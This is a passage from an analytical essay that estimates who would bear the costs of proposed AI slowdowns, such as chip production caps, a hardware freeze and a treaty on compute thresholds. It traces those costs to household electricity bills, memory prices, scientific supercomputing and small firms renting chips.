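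Researchers at Rutgers (2026) found that bills near new data centres rose by only $1 to $2 a month on a bill of about $164, and the increase was not statistically significant in their stricter tests. But they compared neighbourhoods, so the study can't detect price increases across a whole grid, which households in the comparison group would pay too. For PJM customers, the market monitor's figure of $10 a month is probably more accurate. Elsewhere the effect has been small so far. Goldman Sachs expects AI construction to raise US electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and by another 3% by 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

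### Moratoria and special tariffs

Many local governments have acted without waiting for better evidence. Watten and colleagues report that numerous US cities and towns have enacted moratoria on new data centres and that lawmakers in several states have introduced bans. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025. In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. NetChoice, a technology industry lobby group, describes the pledge as an assurance that data centres would not raise consumers' bills.

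Other states have changed what data centres pay. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts for very large customers. In 2025 Ohio's regulators let the utility AEP Ohio charge new data centres for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Developers then cut their requests for power by more than half, which suggests that many of the projects were speculative. According to BTW Media, PJM's market monitor wants to go further and make data centres either buy capacity through 15-year contracts in a separate auction or bring their own power plants.

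| Measure | Who pays | What households may still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Town moratorium | Developers, and the town in lost tax revenue | The same wholesale price, if the project moves elsewhere on the grid |
| National moratorium | Buyers of AI computing, as under a production cap | Lines and plants already built for cancelled projects |
| Minimum bills and long contracts | Data-centre owners, even for power they don't use | Higher wholesale prices |
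| Separate auction or own power plants | Data-centre owners | Higher prices for gas and turbines |
| Voluntary pledge | Companies that signed, if they keep it | Costs from companies that didn't sign |

Data-centre owners could afford to pay much more for electricity. An H100 costs about $31,000, or roughly $6,000 a year over five years. With its share of cooling and other equipment, it uses about 12 megawatt-hours a year, which cost about $1,000 at $80 per megawatt-hour. Doubling the electricity price would raise the cost of computing by only about 14%.

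A separate auction could spare households most of the cost without slowing AI much, which weakens the case for counting lower bills as a benefit of a slowdown. Only the savings that such rules would not provide should count as a benefit. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that governments have mostly not adopted these rules and that new power plants take years to build.

Relief would also be slow and uneven. PJM has already held its auctions for the period through May 2029, so lower demand would do little to reduce capacity charges before then. In Zhou and colleagues' model, cancelling a quarter of the announced projects cuts the wholesale part of the increase from 1.12 cents to 0.76, but cancelling three quarters cuts it only to 0.67. A freeze on hardware progress could increase these costs instead, because older chips use more electricity per calculation.

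### A PC buyer's gain and loss

Suppose AI companies buy half the world's DRAM, and a cap on AI chips cuts their purchases by 30%. Out of every 100 units, 15 become available to other buyers, and the price has to fall until those buyers want 65 units instead of 50.

The elasticity of their demand is probably low. Phone-processor shipments fell by nearly 20% while memory prices rose about 4.5-fold, which implies an elasticity near 0.15. Makers also put less memory in each device, so the true elasticity is higher. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by 41%, so the $675 memory kit costs about $400 and the buyer saves $275. With an elasticity of 1, the buyer saves $156.

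The buyer may lose something through a slower processor. By the earlier estimate, phone processors would be 3–5% slower after three years if AI customers disappeared. A 30% cut in AI chips would make them only about 1% slower. If the processor costs $300 and buyers value speed in proportion to price, each buyer loses about $3. Buyers often pay more than that for a little extra speed. If a processor that is 20% faster costs twice as much, the loss is about $15.

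| Measure | Saving on memory now | Loss on the processor after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% cut in AI chips | $275 | $3 to $15 |
| 30% cut plus a ban on better manufacturing processes | $275 | $45 to $225 |
| Freeze on hardware progress, no limit on the number of chips | None | $45 to $225 |

*The two lower rows assume that the ban or freeze makes processors 15% slower than they would have been.*

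A cap on AI chips would help this buyer, but a ban on better chips would hurt them unless it came with a cap. A ban alone might even raise the price of memory, because AI companies would need more of the old chips, and more memory to go with them, to do the same work.

The same arithmetic gives a large offset for the whole market. If other buyers spend $100 billion a quarter on DRAM, a 41% price cut is worth about $46 billion to them. In the earlier example of a cap at 70 units, buyers of AI chips would lose about $41 billion on one quarter's Nvidia sales. But the memory makers would lose about $82 billion in revenue, so most of the gain to PC and phone buyers would come out of the profits of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The offset therefore lowers the cost of a slowdown much more for device buyers than for the world as a whole.

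### How long cheaper memory would last

The first savings could arrive late. AI companies with long-term contracts would have to resell memory they no longer needed or persuade the makers to release them from the contracts. High-bandwidth memory doesn't fit in a phone or PC, so factories would have to switch back to ordinary kinds, which would take months.

Prices will probably come down eventually without a slowdown. In TrendForce's central scenario, DRAM prices start to fall in the first quarter of 2028 (GeekRadar, *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does*, 2026). Samsung has warned that the shortage could last until 2028 (Amir, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*, 2026). A cap that took effect in early 2027 would therefore bring buyers relief a year or two earlier than they could otherwise expect it.

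Memory makers would respond by investing less. All three are adding capacity and opening new factories, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), so supply would keep growing for a while after AI demand fell, and prices could drop below cost. When that happened in the last slump, SK Hynix announced that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. New factories take two or three years to build, so such cuts would affect prices around 2030. Ordinary memory would then sell for roughly what it costs to make, as it probably would have without a cap.

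Two or three years of cheaper memory therefore seems a reasonable guess. A short pause might leave device buyers worse off, because AI companies would resume buying after memory makers had stopped building factories, causing another shortage. A cap with a published schedule would let memory makers plan for the growth it allowed.

Some proposals would bring no relief at first. Plan A's production cap is above today's growth rate, and MIRI's treaty initially sets no limit on the number of AI chips. Larsen and Dean's rule moves computing from research to customers, so demand for memory would not fall until companies bought fewer chips. One company slowing down voluntarily would probably not help phone buyers, since other cloud companies have been taking whatever memory their rivals give up.

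## Trace the cost to scientific computing

Many scientists use AI chips. The fastest computers in American and European laboratories run on processors from the same product lines that AI companies buy. A law that limits those chips would therefore also limit weather models and molecular simulations, unless it exempts scientific uses.

### Which sciences need large machines

A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one problem. Weather and climate centres use supercomputers to divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how air and heat move between cells. Chemists and biologists simulate how molecules fold and bind, and physicists simulate fusion plasmas and exploding stars.

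Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, searched the acknowledgements of scientific papers for supercomputing centres. Just under 1% of all papers in 2024 acknowledged one, six times the share in 2015. The search catches only 62–70% of the papers that used a centre, so the true share is probably about 1.5%. Chemistry, physics and astronomy, materials science, engineering and computer science produced just over three quarters of the papers found.

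The TOP500 list ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations. In June 2026, 277 of the 500 used accelerators, mostly GPUs, alongside ordinary processors, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Of these, 107 used the Nvidia generation that includes the H100. Some belong to companies such as Microsoft, but the list also includes El Capitan and Frontier in the United States, which use AMD chips, and JUPITER in Germany, which uses Nvidia's. Japan's Fugaku and China's LineShine, the current leader, use no GPUs. The next machines at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany and at two American national laboratories will use Nvidia's new Rubin chip, according to NVIDIA (2026).

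### Who would cross the 16-chip line

TOP500 publishes each machine's core count, which is enough to calculate its number of chips and compare that with the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities. JUPITER and the University of Toulouse's KAIROS both use Nvidia's GH200, which counts as 204 cores and contains one GPU about as fast as an H100. JUPITER therefore has 23,536 chips (4,801,344 cores), and KAIROS has 64 (13,056 cores).

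| Machine | Rank, June 2026 | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the 16-chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER Booster, Jülich | 5 | 23,536 | 1,471 |
| Alps, Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 10 | 10,400 | 650 |
| Capella, Dresden University of Technology | 88 | 576 | 36 |
| Otus, Paderborn University | 313 | 108 | 7 |
| KAIROS, University of Toulouse | 446 | 64 | 4 |

*Chip counts follow from the published core counts and treat each GH200 as one H100.*

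Even KAIROS, with about $2 million worth of chips, is four times over the limit. Yet JUPITER, one of the world's five fastest scientific machines, has only about 0.16% of the AI compute that companies had sold by late 2025.

A machine above the limit could keep running under inspection. The treaty's training thresholds apply to AI models, so a climate simulation of any size would need no approval, but inspectors would have to confirm that it was a climate simulation. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access to the chips at first. That access would be awkward at Lawrence Livermore, where El Capitan simulates nuclear weapons, because the treaty is meant to help the United States and China verify each other's compliance. The drafters acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

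The treaty would also require scientists to get permission to train AI models with more than 10^22 FLOP, and would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. At full speed, JUPITER would pass the first threshold in about seven minutes and the second in about 12 hours. KAIROS would take about two days and six months, respectively. Some biology models have already passed the second threshold. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model for designing proteins, with about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would forbid a similar run unless its governing body granted an exemption.

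### Arithmetic that AI doesn't need

AI models work well with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the newest chips also support 4-bit numbers. Many simulations need 64-bit (double-precision) numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits, compared with about 7 for 32-bit numbers and 3 for 16-bit ones. A simulation may take millions of steps, each starting from the rounded result of the last, so small errors can build up.

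Circuits for 64-bit arithmetic take up chip space that AI customers would rather use for something else. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (January 2026) concludes that Nvidia is deprioritizing high precision to keep up with AI demand. Matsuoka's *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) reports that Nvidia's B300 has about 1.3 teraflops (trillion operations per second) of 64-bit performance, compared with about 40 for the B200, which uses the same basic design. TechBriefly's *Nvidia Rubin GPUs 200 teraflops FP64 from software emulation* (2026) reports 33 for Rubin, one less than the four-year-old H100.

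Many simulations spend more time waiting for data from memory than doing arithmetic. One common type updates each point on a grid from its neighbours and does about half an operation for every byte it reads. Its top speed in operations per second is therefore about half the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, or the chip's peak double-precision speed, whichever is lower.

| Chip | Double precision (teraflops) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Top speed on the grid calculation (teraflops) |
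|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 34 | 3.35 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 1.3 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 5 | 23.3 | 5 |

The B300 is slower at this job than the H100, which is three years older. These scientists would have lost nothing if a freeze had kept Nvidia from moving from the B200 to the B300, but they would lose most of a threefold improvement if a freeze stopped Rubin.

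Chip makers' main answer is emulation, which builds one 64-bit multiplication out of many 8-bit ones. Nvidia lists 200 teraflops for Rubin when it multiplies large matrices this way. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) think the method suits less than 10% of scientific computing. They tested it on three current chips. On the two with strong double precision, the 8-bit integer version beat the built-in circuits only for matrices of roughly 4,000 rows or more, and for very large ones it needed up to three times the memory. They also measured 131 calculations from 11 scientific programs and benchmarks. Most were limited by memory on AMD's current chip, but about 50 would be limited by double precision on Rubin, and about 100 on the MI455X.

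Matsuoka, who directs the supercomputing centre at Japan's RIKEN institute, argues that 8-bit arithmetic can do most of the matrix work in simulations, including grid calculations. He makes an exception for three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which are common in simulations of molecules and turbulence. On the B300, these transforms would take five to seven times as long as the memory speed alone would allow.

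Both sides have commercial ties. Świrydowicz and colleagues work for AMD, which sells chips with strong double precision, and RIKEN has chosen Nvidia to supply GPUs for its next supercomputer. Matsuoka modeled the speeds that ideal software could reach, whereas the AMD team timed existing software. The AMD team's pessimism is therefore the better guide for a laboratory buying a machine now, though Matsuoka could turn out to be right if software improves.

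Some scientists can avoid the problem by doing most of a calculation at low precision and only the sensitive parts in double precision. El Capitan runs about ten times faster on a benchmark that allows this than on one that requires double precision throughout, and reaches the same accuracy. Climate modellers have experimented with reduced precision too, but each program needs careful checking, and that work needs funding.

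### Scientists already struggle to get chips

Only 27 new machines joined the TOP500 in November 2026, down from 45 a year earlier and the fewest ever, and the top ten didn't change, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the drop to AI data centres taking up new hardware. That is plausible, but owners enter the list voluntarily, and some large systems never appear on it, including one at the University of Illinois (The Next Platform, 2025).

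Governments with enough money can still buy supercomputers. The US Department of Energy's new Lux machine entered the TOP500 list at number 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). AMD is building Lux and a second machine for the department in a $1 billion deal.

University researchers have less to spend. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use between one and eight GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines. The sample is small and contains only AI researchers, who probably need GPUs more than most scientists. But the survey suggests that a typical research group would stay under the 16-chip limit with its own equipment and exceed it only on a shared campus cluster.

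Renting cloud machines doesn't suit simulations well. According to *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025), a scientist may need a large cluster for a few short runs a month, with every machine available at once. Cloud companies discount machines that they can take back at any time, but losing one can ruin the whole run. The most expensive machines are often unavailable in the numbers a simulation needs. In one test, a cloud company charged researchers $4,000 for time spent waiting for machines they never got.

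Sochat and Milroy of Livermore found that an Amazon machine with eight H100s cost $55 to $92 an hour on demand, but $31 if reserved in advance. Long-term discounts require a one- or three-year contract, which is hard to sign with a one-off grant. A limit on chip production would make on-demand machines scarcer still, so scientists could lose access even if the listed price barely rose.

### Computing and discovery

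Bianchini and colleagues also tested whether computing is associated with better science. They collected more than five million AI papers and about 228,000 supercomputing papers from 2000 to 2024, across 27 fields, and measured how often each kind was among the 1% most cited. In biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, 5% of the papers that combined AI with supercomputing were in that top 1%, five times the expected share.

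They then estimated the chance that a paper introduced a term that later papers reused. After adjusting for authors' institutions and past citations, they found it was about 5% for papers that used neither tool, 7–8% for papers that used one, and 16% for papers that used both. But stronger research groups may get these tools first, and Bianchini and colleagues say their data can't show that the tools caused the difference.

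About 1.5% of papers use supercomputers, and about a sixth of those also use AI. If supercomputers did cause the whole difference, losing all of them would eliminate roughly 1% of the papers that introduce lasting new terms. That is a small share, and a freeze would only slow the machines down. But this measure counts a new word in computer science the same as a new treatment for cancer.

The same study finds growing inequality between countries. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025, and China had about 15%. Over the past decade, publications that use AI or supercomputers have become more concentrated in a few countries, while other science has stayed about as evenly spread or become slightly more so. Countries with more computing power also publish more of the novel, highly cited work that combines AI and supercomputers. A freeze on production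 might preserve today's ranking, since a country with few machines now would have trouble buying its first large one.

### China's supercomputers without American chips

China's Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013, at 34 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 teraflops). It ran on Intel processors, and its operators planned to use newer ones to reach about 100 petaflops. In 2015 the US government refused Intel a licence to supply them and blacklisted the centre that ran the machine, saying China had used its Tianhe computers for work on nuclear weapons. The upgraded Tianhe-2 did not appear on the TOP500 list until 2018, with Chinese accelerators and a speed of 61 petaflops. Because of the refusal, its users waited at least two years longer for the upgrade and got about 40% less speed than planned.

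But in June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place at 93 petaflops with processors designed in China. Its designers had built an earlier Sunway machine with Chinese processors by 2011, so the refusal didn't create TaihuLight, but it probably persuaded Beijing to rely more on such machines. TaihuLight had slow memory, and it scored below the older Tianhe-2 on a benchmark closer to real simulations. Chinese teams rewrote their programs to suit it, and one team won the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the top award in the field, for simulating the atmosphere.

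LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the first Chinese machine to lead the list since TaihuLight in 2017, according to TOP500 (2026). It reaches 2.2 exaflops (2,200 petaflops) without GPUs. It beats El Capitan on the main ranking and on the benchmark closer to real simulations, but it is less than half as fast on the mixed-precision benchmark and uses about 17% more electricity per calculation. At $80 a megawatt-hour, the extra electricity adds about $4 million a year to its power bill, which is little for a national project.

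Chinese supercomputing as a whole has done less well than its best machine. China had 18 systems on the November 2026 TOP500 list, compared with 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Some of that gap reflects secrecy, since Chinese centres had stopped submitting new machines. But replacing American processors took a government willing to fund its own for years, and few other countries could have done it.

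Under a worldwide limit such as MIRI's treaty, a country that responded to a shortage by designing a better processor might be doing banned research.

### What a fixed grant would buy

The price changes worked out earlier for each type of measure show how much computing a laboratory with a fixed grant would gain or lose.

| Measure | Price compared with no measure | Computing the grant buys |
|---|---|---|
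| Three-year freeze on hardware progress | 2.9 times | 34% |
| Production cap at 70% of current sales | 1.43 times | 70% |
| Limit on AI companies' capabilities research | 0.50 times | 200% at first |
| Production cap and research limit together | 0.71 times | 140% at first |

The freeze hurts most, though a weather service might notice it less than the table suggests. Halving a grid's spacing in all three dimensions usually means halving the time step too, which takes 16 times the computing. With 2.9 times as much, a forecaster could shrink a 10-kilometre grid only to about 7.7 kilometres. National centres also replace their machines every five or six years, so a centre that bought one just before a three-year freeze might lose nothing. Scientists who train AI models would be affected sooner.

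Supporters of a slowdown can point to the last two rows, where computing is cheaper until chip makers cut production. If AI companies gave up rented chips, scientists could also get the short, large bookings that cloud companies now struggle to provide. But the spare chips would be ones bought for AI, such as the B300, which is poor at double-precision work.

Less AI demand might also encourage companies to design chips for science again. AMD is planning one, the MI430X. It would have up to 200 teraflops of built-in double precision, six times Rubin's figure, according to Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The "Highest Performance" FP64 GPU Ever Built*. Governments have some influence as customers, but the Energy Department's $1 billion deal is less than 1% of what Nvidia earned in one quarter of 2026. AI customers have also paid for faster memory, which most simulations need more than they need extra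 arithmetic. With fewer AI customers, scientists might get chips that suit them better but improve more slowly.

The performance score that regulators use, Total Processing Performance, could block even those chips. A chip that performs 200 teraflops at 64 bits scores 12,800 (200 × 64), which is about 80% of an H100's score and well above the US export threshold of 4,800. The score would be the same if the chip had no AI circuits. LineShine's processors, which aren't GPUs, score at least 3,859 each by the same formula, so the whole machine counts as at least 11,000 H100-equivalents. A score based only on 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic would leave designers free to improve double precision, but AI developers could then look for ways to train models on the 64-bit circuits.

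## Trace the cost to smaller firms

When chips get scarce, a national laboratory can ask its government for a bigger budget, but a small company has to charge its customers more or use less computing. How badly a limit on chips would hurt a small company depends mostly on what it uses them for.

### Builders, renters and customers

Some small firms train their own models. Others rent chips to run models published by someone else, usually as part of their own product. Probably the largest group buys AI services, such as a coding tool or a chatbot subscription, without buying or renting chips.

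In the earlier example, capping production at 70% of current sales raised the price of computing by 43%. That increase would affect the three kinds of firm very differently.

| What the small firm does | Computing or AI services as a share of its costs | Rise in its total costs |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own models | 60% | 26% |
| Rents chips to run published models | 20% | 9% |
| Only buys AI services | 2% | 0.5% |

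*The first share resembles spending at the leading AI companies. The other two are guesses. The last row assumes that the AI company passes on its whole cost increase of about 25%.*

The table assumes that every firm can buy as many chips as it wants at the market price. In practice, a small firm may pay more per chip for compliance, wait longer for delivery, and lose the cheap older chips it relied on.

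### Compliance costs per chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider H200 sales to China case by case. The bureau estimates that exporters will file 100 more applications a year and that each will take 29.7 minutes. The other forms it lists would add at most 19 minutes. If a lawyer's time costs $150 an hour, the paperwork would cost about $122 per order, which is $2.44 a chip for a buyer of 50 and about a quarter of a cent a chip for a buyer of 50,000.

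The estimate covers filling in forms but leaves out most of the work behind them. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay any American order and must list remote users with ties to any of eight countries or territories. An independent American laboratory has to test chips from every shipment, and the customer needs physical security and a way to screen its own users.

The January 2025 rule on chip factories has similar gaps. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) estimates 375 more licence applications a year and a total of 385 hours for 1,704 other submissions, or under 14 minutes each. But a chip designer that wants to join the trusted list must describe its ownership, the chips it plans to make and its record keeping, and agree to inspections by US officials. That would take a small company without a compliance department much longer than 14 minutes.

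Neither rule includes an analysis of the cost to small businesses. US law requires one only when an agency must first seek public comment, and export controls are exempt from the comment requirement. The full cost is therefore a guess, but the arithmetic shows how much order size matters.

| Fixed cost of complying | Per chip, 50 chips | Per chip, 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $122 (forms only) | $2.44 | Under 1 cent |
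| $50,000 | $1,000 (3% of an H100's price) | $1 |
| $500,000 | $10,000 (32%) | $10 |

If the fixed cost is $50,000, the Plan A supporter's guess of a few percent would be about right for a buyer of 50 chips but roughly a thousand times too high for a buyer of 50,000. Some costs grow with the order, because a large buyer has more shipments to test and more buildings to guard. But even if the large buyer spent 20 times as much in total as the small one, it would pay only $20 a chip.

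A firm with 50 H100s would exceed the 16-chip limit in MIRI's proposed treaty and would have to move its chips to a monitored facility. It might well sell them and rent instead, since a cloud company can spread the cost of inspections over thousands of customers. Compliance costs would then limit small firms' ownership of chips more than their use of them, and leave these firms dependent on renting.

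### Who got chips in the shortage of 2026

Rents for AI chips rose steeply from late 2025, although sources measure them differently. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) surveys more than 100 cloud companies and customers about one-year contracts. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* and a Korean report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, use hourly rents tracked by Ornn, a platform for trading computing time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares what customers paid with what cloud companies advertised.

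| Date | Chip and type of price | Rent per chip-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| Spring 2026 | Blackwell, hourly | $4.08, up from $2.75 two months earlier | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | H100, hourly | $3.28, up from $2.69 a month earlier | 정 |
| September 2026 | B200, hourly | $6.75 | 정 |
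| October 2026 | H100, actual transactions | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | H100, median advertised rate | $3.53 | EconoTimes |

The advertised rate in October was 29% above the transaction price. Small customers presumably pay closer to the advertised rate because they have little bargaining power. However, the two rates come from different samples, and the advertised median is based on only 36 listings. Posted rates were still rising that month. Nebius, another AI cloud company, had just raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

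Availability was often a bigger problem than price. Cloud companies rarely change their hourly rates, so when demand jumps they run out of chips. SemiAnalysis found that by March 2026 hourly rentals were sold out for every type of chip. Half of the cloud companies it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In June, *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a summary of an analyst's note on the Chinese financial portal 中财网, put the wait for an order of 1,000 chips at 12 to 15 months. That is weak evidence for the exact length of the wait, but it is consistent with SemiAnalysis's findings.

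The leading AI developers got most of the new capacity by signing four- and five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips at a time. Cloud companies like these contracts because each one replaces dozens of small sales and lenders will finance a data centre that already has a tenant. The developers also renewed the contracts on their old H100s, so those chips never came back on the market.

CoreWeave, one of the largest AI cloud companies, raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and started requiring smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one, according to The Decoder. Suppose a start-up needs 64 H100s for three months. At $2.35 an hour per chip, that costs about $330,000. A three-year contract at the same rate costs $3.95 million, and a seller that requires 20% in advance would ask for $790,000. The start-up can sublet the time it doesn't need, as some renters have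 done, but then it has to find and manage tenants.

Long contracts would also change who pays for a cap on production. In the example, the cap cuts supply from 100 units to 70. Suppose large firms have contracts for 60 units at the old price of 1, sellers honour those contracts first, and small firms had been buying the other 40 units as needed. Small firms then have to bid for the remaining 10. With an elasticity of 1, the price they pay rises to 4 and they lose 55.5, while the large firms lose nothing.

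If the large firms are free to sublet, they release 18 units, the price settles at 1.43 for everyone, and small firms lose only 14.3. The large firms end up 4.3 better off than before the cap, because they earn more by subletting those units than the units were worth to them. Plan A would require buyers to get permission before reselling chips. If governments applied the same rule to rented computing time, small firms would lose much more.

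### Yesterday's chips

Small firms often save money by using older chips, because when large developers move to a new generation, the rent on the old one normally falls. Before late 2025 most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall once Blackwell chips arrived, but companies that couldn't get Blackwell chips rented H100s instead. In September 2026 a B200 cost about twice as much to rent as an H100 but, by Nvidia's specifications, performed about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations, so the older chip had become more expensive per 8-bit operation.

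If H100 rents had fallen by a third in the year after October 2025, in line with the trend in the price of computing, they would have reached about $1.14. The transaction price was $2.74, or 2.4 times as much. The comparison is rough because it mixes two price measures, but it shows that a small firm could lose the benefit of hardware progress even though no government had capped production.

A freeze on hardware progress would prolong the loss, since large developers would have no newer generation to move to. A cap on production would also give them a reason to keep their old chips. Factories probably wouldn't make enough older chips to compensate. *The GPU supply supercycle is here*, by the cloud company Runpod, says Nvidia has stopped making the H100 and H200 to make room for Blackwell. Nvidia was still supplying H200s to China in 2026, however. Runpod also says the largest technology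 companies are reserving factory output three or more years ahead.

Small firms that already own H100s gain from all this, and start-ups that haven't bought any chips yet lose.

### What power shortages did to small factories in India

Indian factories faced rationing long before AI companies did. Electricity prices didn't rise enough to match demand to supply, so power companies cut customers off. *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell, 2016) studies the effect on manufacturers between 1992 and 2010.

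Comparing states with large and small power shortages would give misleading results, because fast growth can cause shortages and bad government can cause both shortages and low productivity. Allcott and colleagues instead used changes in the water available to hydroelectric dams, after accounting for rainfall in each state. Less water means less electricity, but it shouldn't affect factories in any other way. They matched these changes to a government survey with about 616,000 yearly records from 225,000 factories.

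Each extra percentage point of shortage cut the average plant's revenue by 1.1%. Spending on materials fell by about as much, because a textile mill that stops for the afternoon leaves its thread on the looms and uses it later. Productivity fell much less than revenue.

The researchers then built an economic model of the plants and simulated the shortage of 2005, when supply fell about 7% short of demand. The average plant lost 5.6% of its revenue. How much profit a plant lost depended on whether it had a generator.

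| Share of profit lost in the simulation | Plants with a generator | Plants without one |
|---|---|---|
| From lost or more expensive production | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| From the cost of the generator | 7.7% | None |
| Total | 8.0% | 10.0% |

Running a generator cost about 55% more than buying power from the grid, but electricity was only about 5% of revenue, so outages had little effect on plants with generators. Small plants often didn't have one, because small generators cost more per unit of capacity. A generator with ten times the capacity costs only about 6.8 times as much. A plant with ten employees lost about 6% of its profit before generator costs, and a plant with 100 employees lost about 2%. In a simulation of the same shortage with no generators, losses were about the same for plants of every size.

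The gap between 6% and 2% overstates the difference because it leaves out what the larger plants spent on generators. The gap is also a model estimate, since the data were too noisy to measure it directly. On the other hand, the survey excludes most workshops with fewer than ten workers, which were probably even less likely to own a generator.

A long-term computing contract protects a firm from shortages much as a generator protects a plant from power cuts, and large firms get these contracts on better terms. Plants with generators lost little from more expensive power, while plants without them lost a lot when they had no power. Similarly, a firm that rents chips would probably do better to pay 43% more for them than to wait a year.

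Firms that only buy AI services can be shut out too. According to *AI compute crisis 2026*, by the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), Anthropic limited its newest model to about 40 organisations in spring 2026 because of both scarce computing power and security concerns. But firms that are shut out can usually switch to a weaker model as a cheap backup.

Allcott and colleagues also simulated a possible way to protect small firms, a discount for plants that agreed to lose power first. Only 8% of plants, mostly large ones with generators, had to accept it, and the average loss of profit before generator costs fell from 5.6% to 0.4%. In a chip shortage, the customers best able to wait may be AI developers with research runs they can postpone. A limit on their research would make them absorb much of the shortage, but without a discount.

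### Would a slowdown protect the leading labs?

Critics say a slowdown would protect the companies that already lead in AI. Reed Albergotti (2026) made this case in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Ben Thompson (2026) thinks the safety concern is sincere, but writes in *Frontier Overhangs* that pacing "also happens to address several distinct problems faced by the frontier labs". These problems built up because models have been improving quickly, and a slowdown would give the labs time to deal with them.

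A coordinated slowdown could give AI companies some financial relief, according to *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026). These companies have to pay for one research cycle after another while buying enough computing to serve customers. Hsiao adds that public evidence doesn't show that cost pressure motivated the calls for a slowdown.

Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19%. If a company like that gave up the freed computing instead of using it for other work, and if computing made up 54% to 62% of its spending, its total costs would fall by 24% to 28%. The four- and five-year contracts would prevent it from saving all of that quickly.

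The labs could benefit from a slowdown whatever their motives. Whether small firms would lose depends on how the rules treat them, starting with the training threshold. An H100 running at full speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. At a rental price of $2.35 an hour, reaching each threshold would cost the following amounts.

| Rule | Threshold | Cost of a training run that reaches it |
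|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty, approval and monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | $6,500 |
| MIRI treaty, ban | 10^24 FLOP | $650,000 |
| US reporting proposal of 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | $65 million |

*Real training runs don't reach full speed, so they would probably cost at least twice as much.*

The US proposal would have applied only to very large companies, which would have had to file quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). It also covered clusters that can perform 10^20 operations a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. That is about 100,000 H100s, or $3 billion worth of chips. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) still objected that reporting could burden open-source projects, which don't have owners in the usual sense, but only enormous projects would have been affected.

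The critics have a stronger case against the MIRI treaty. A start-up would need approval for a training run that costs less than a used car, and it couldn't train anything close to the best current models. The leading labs could presumably keep selling their existing models, protected from new competitors, but they would lose the next generation of models, which many of their investors are paying for.

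A high threshold would instead slow only the largest developers. Smaller ones could keep improving until they caught up, and the leaders would then find it harder to charge more than their rivals.

Larsen and Dean's rule would create a different problem for small model builders. If a start-up with 100 rented chips and no customers could use only 15% of its computing to improve its model, it would have nothing useful to do with the other 85 chips. A large lab could use the rest of its chips to serve customers. The rule would need an exemption for small developers.

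A cap on research would mostly help other small firms. Firms that buy AI services would benefit first, because the labs could use the freed chips to serve them. Firms that rent chips would benefit only if the labs gave up some of their own rental contracts, and during the 2026 shortage the labs renewed even their contracts for old H100s.

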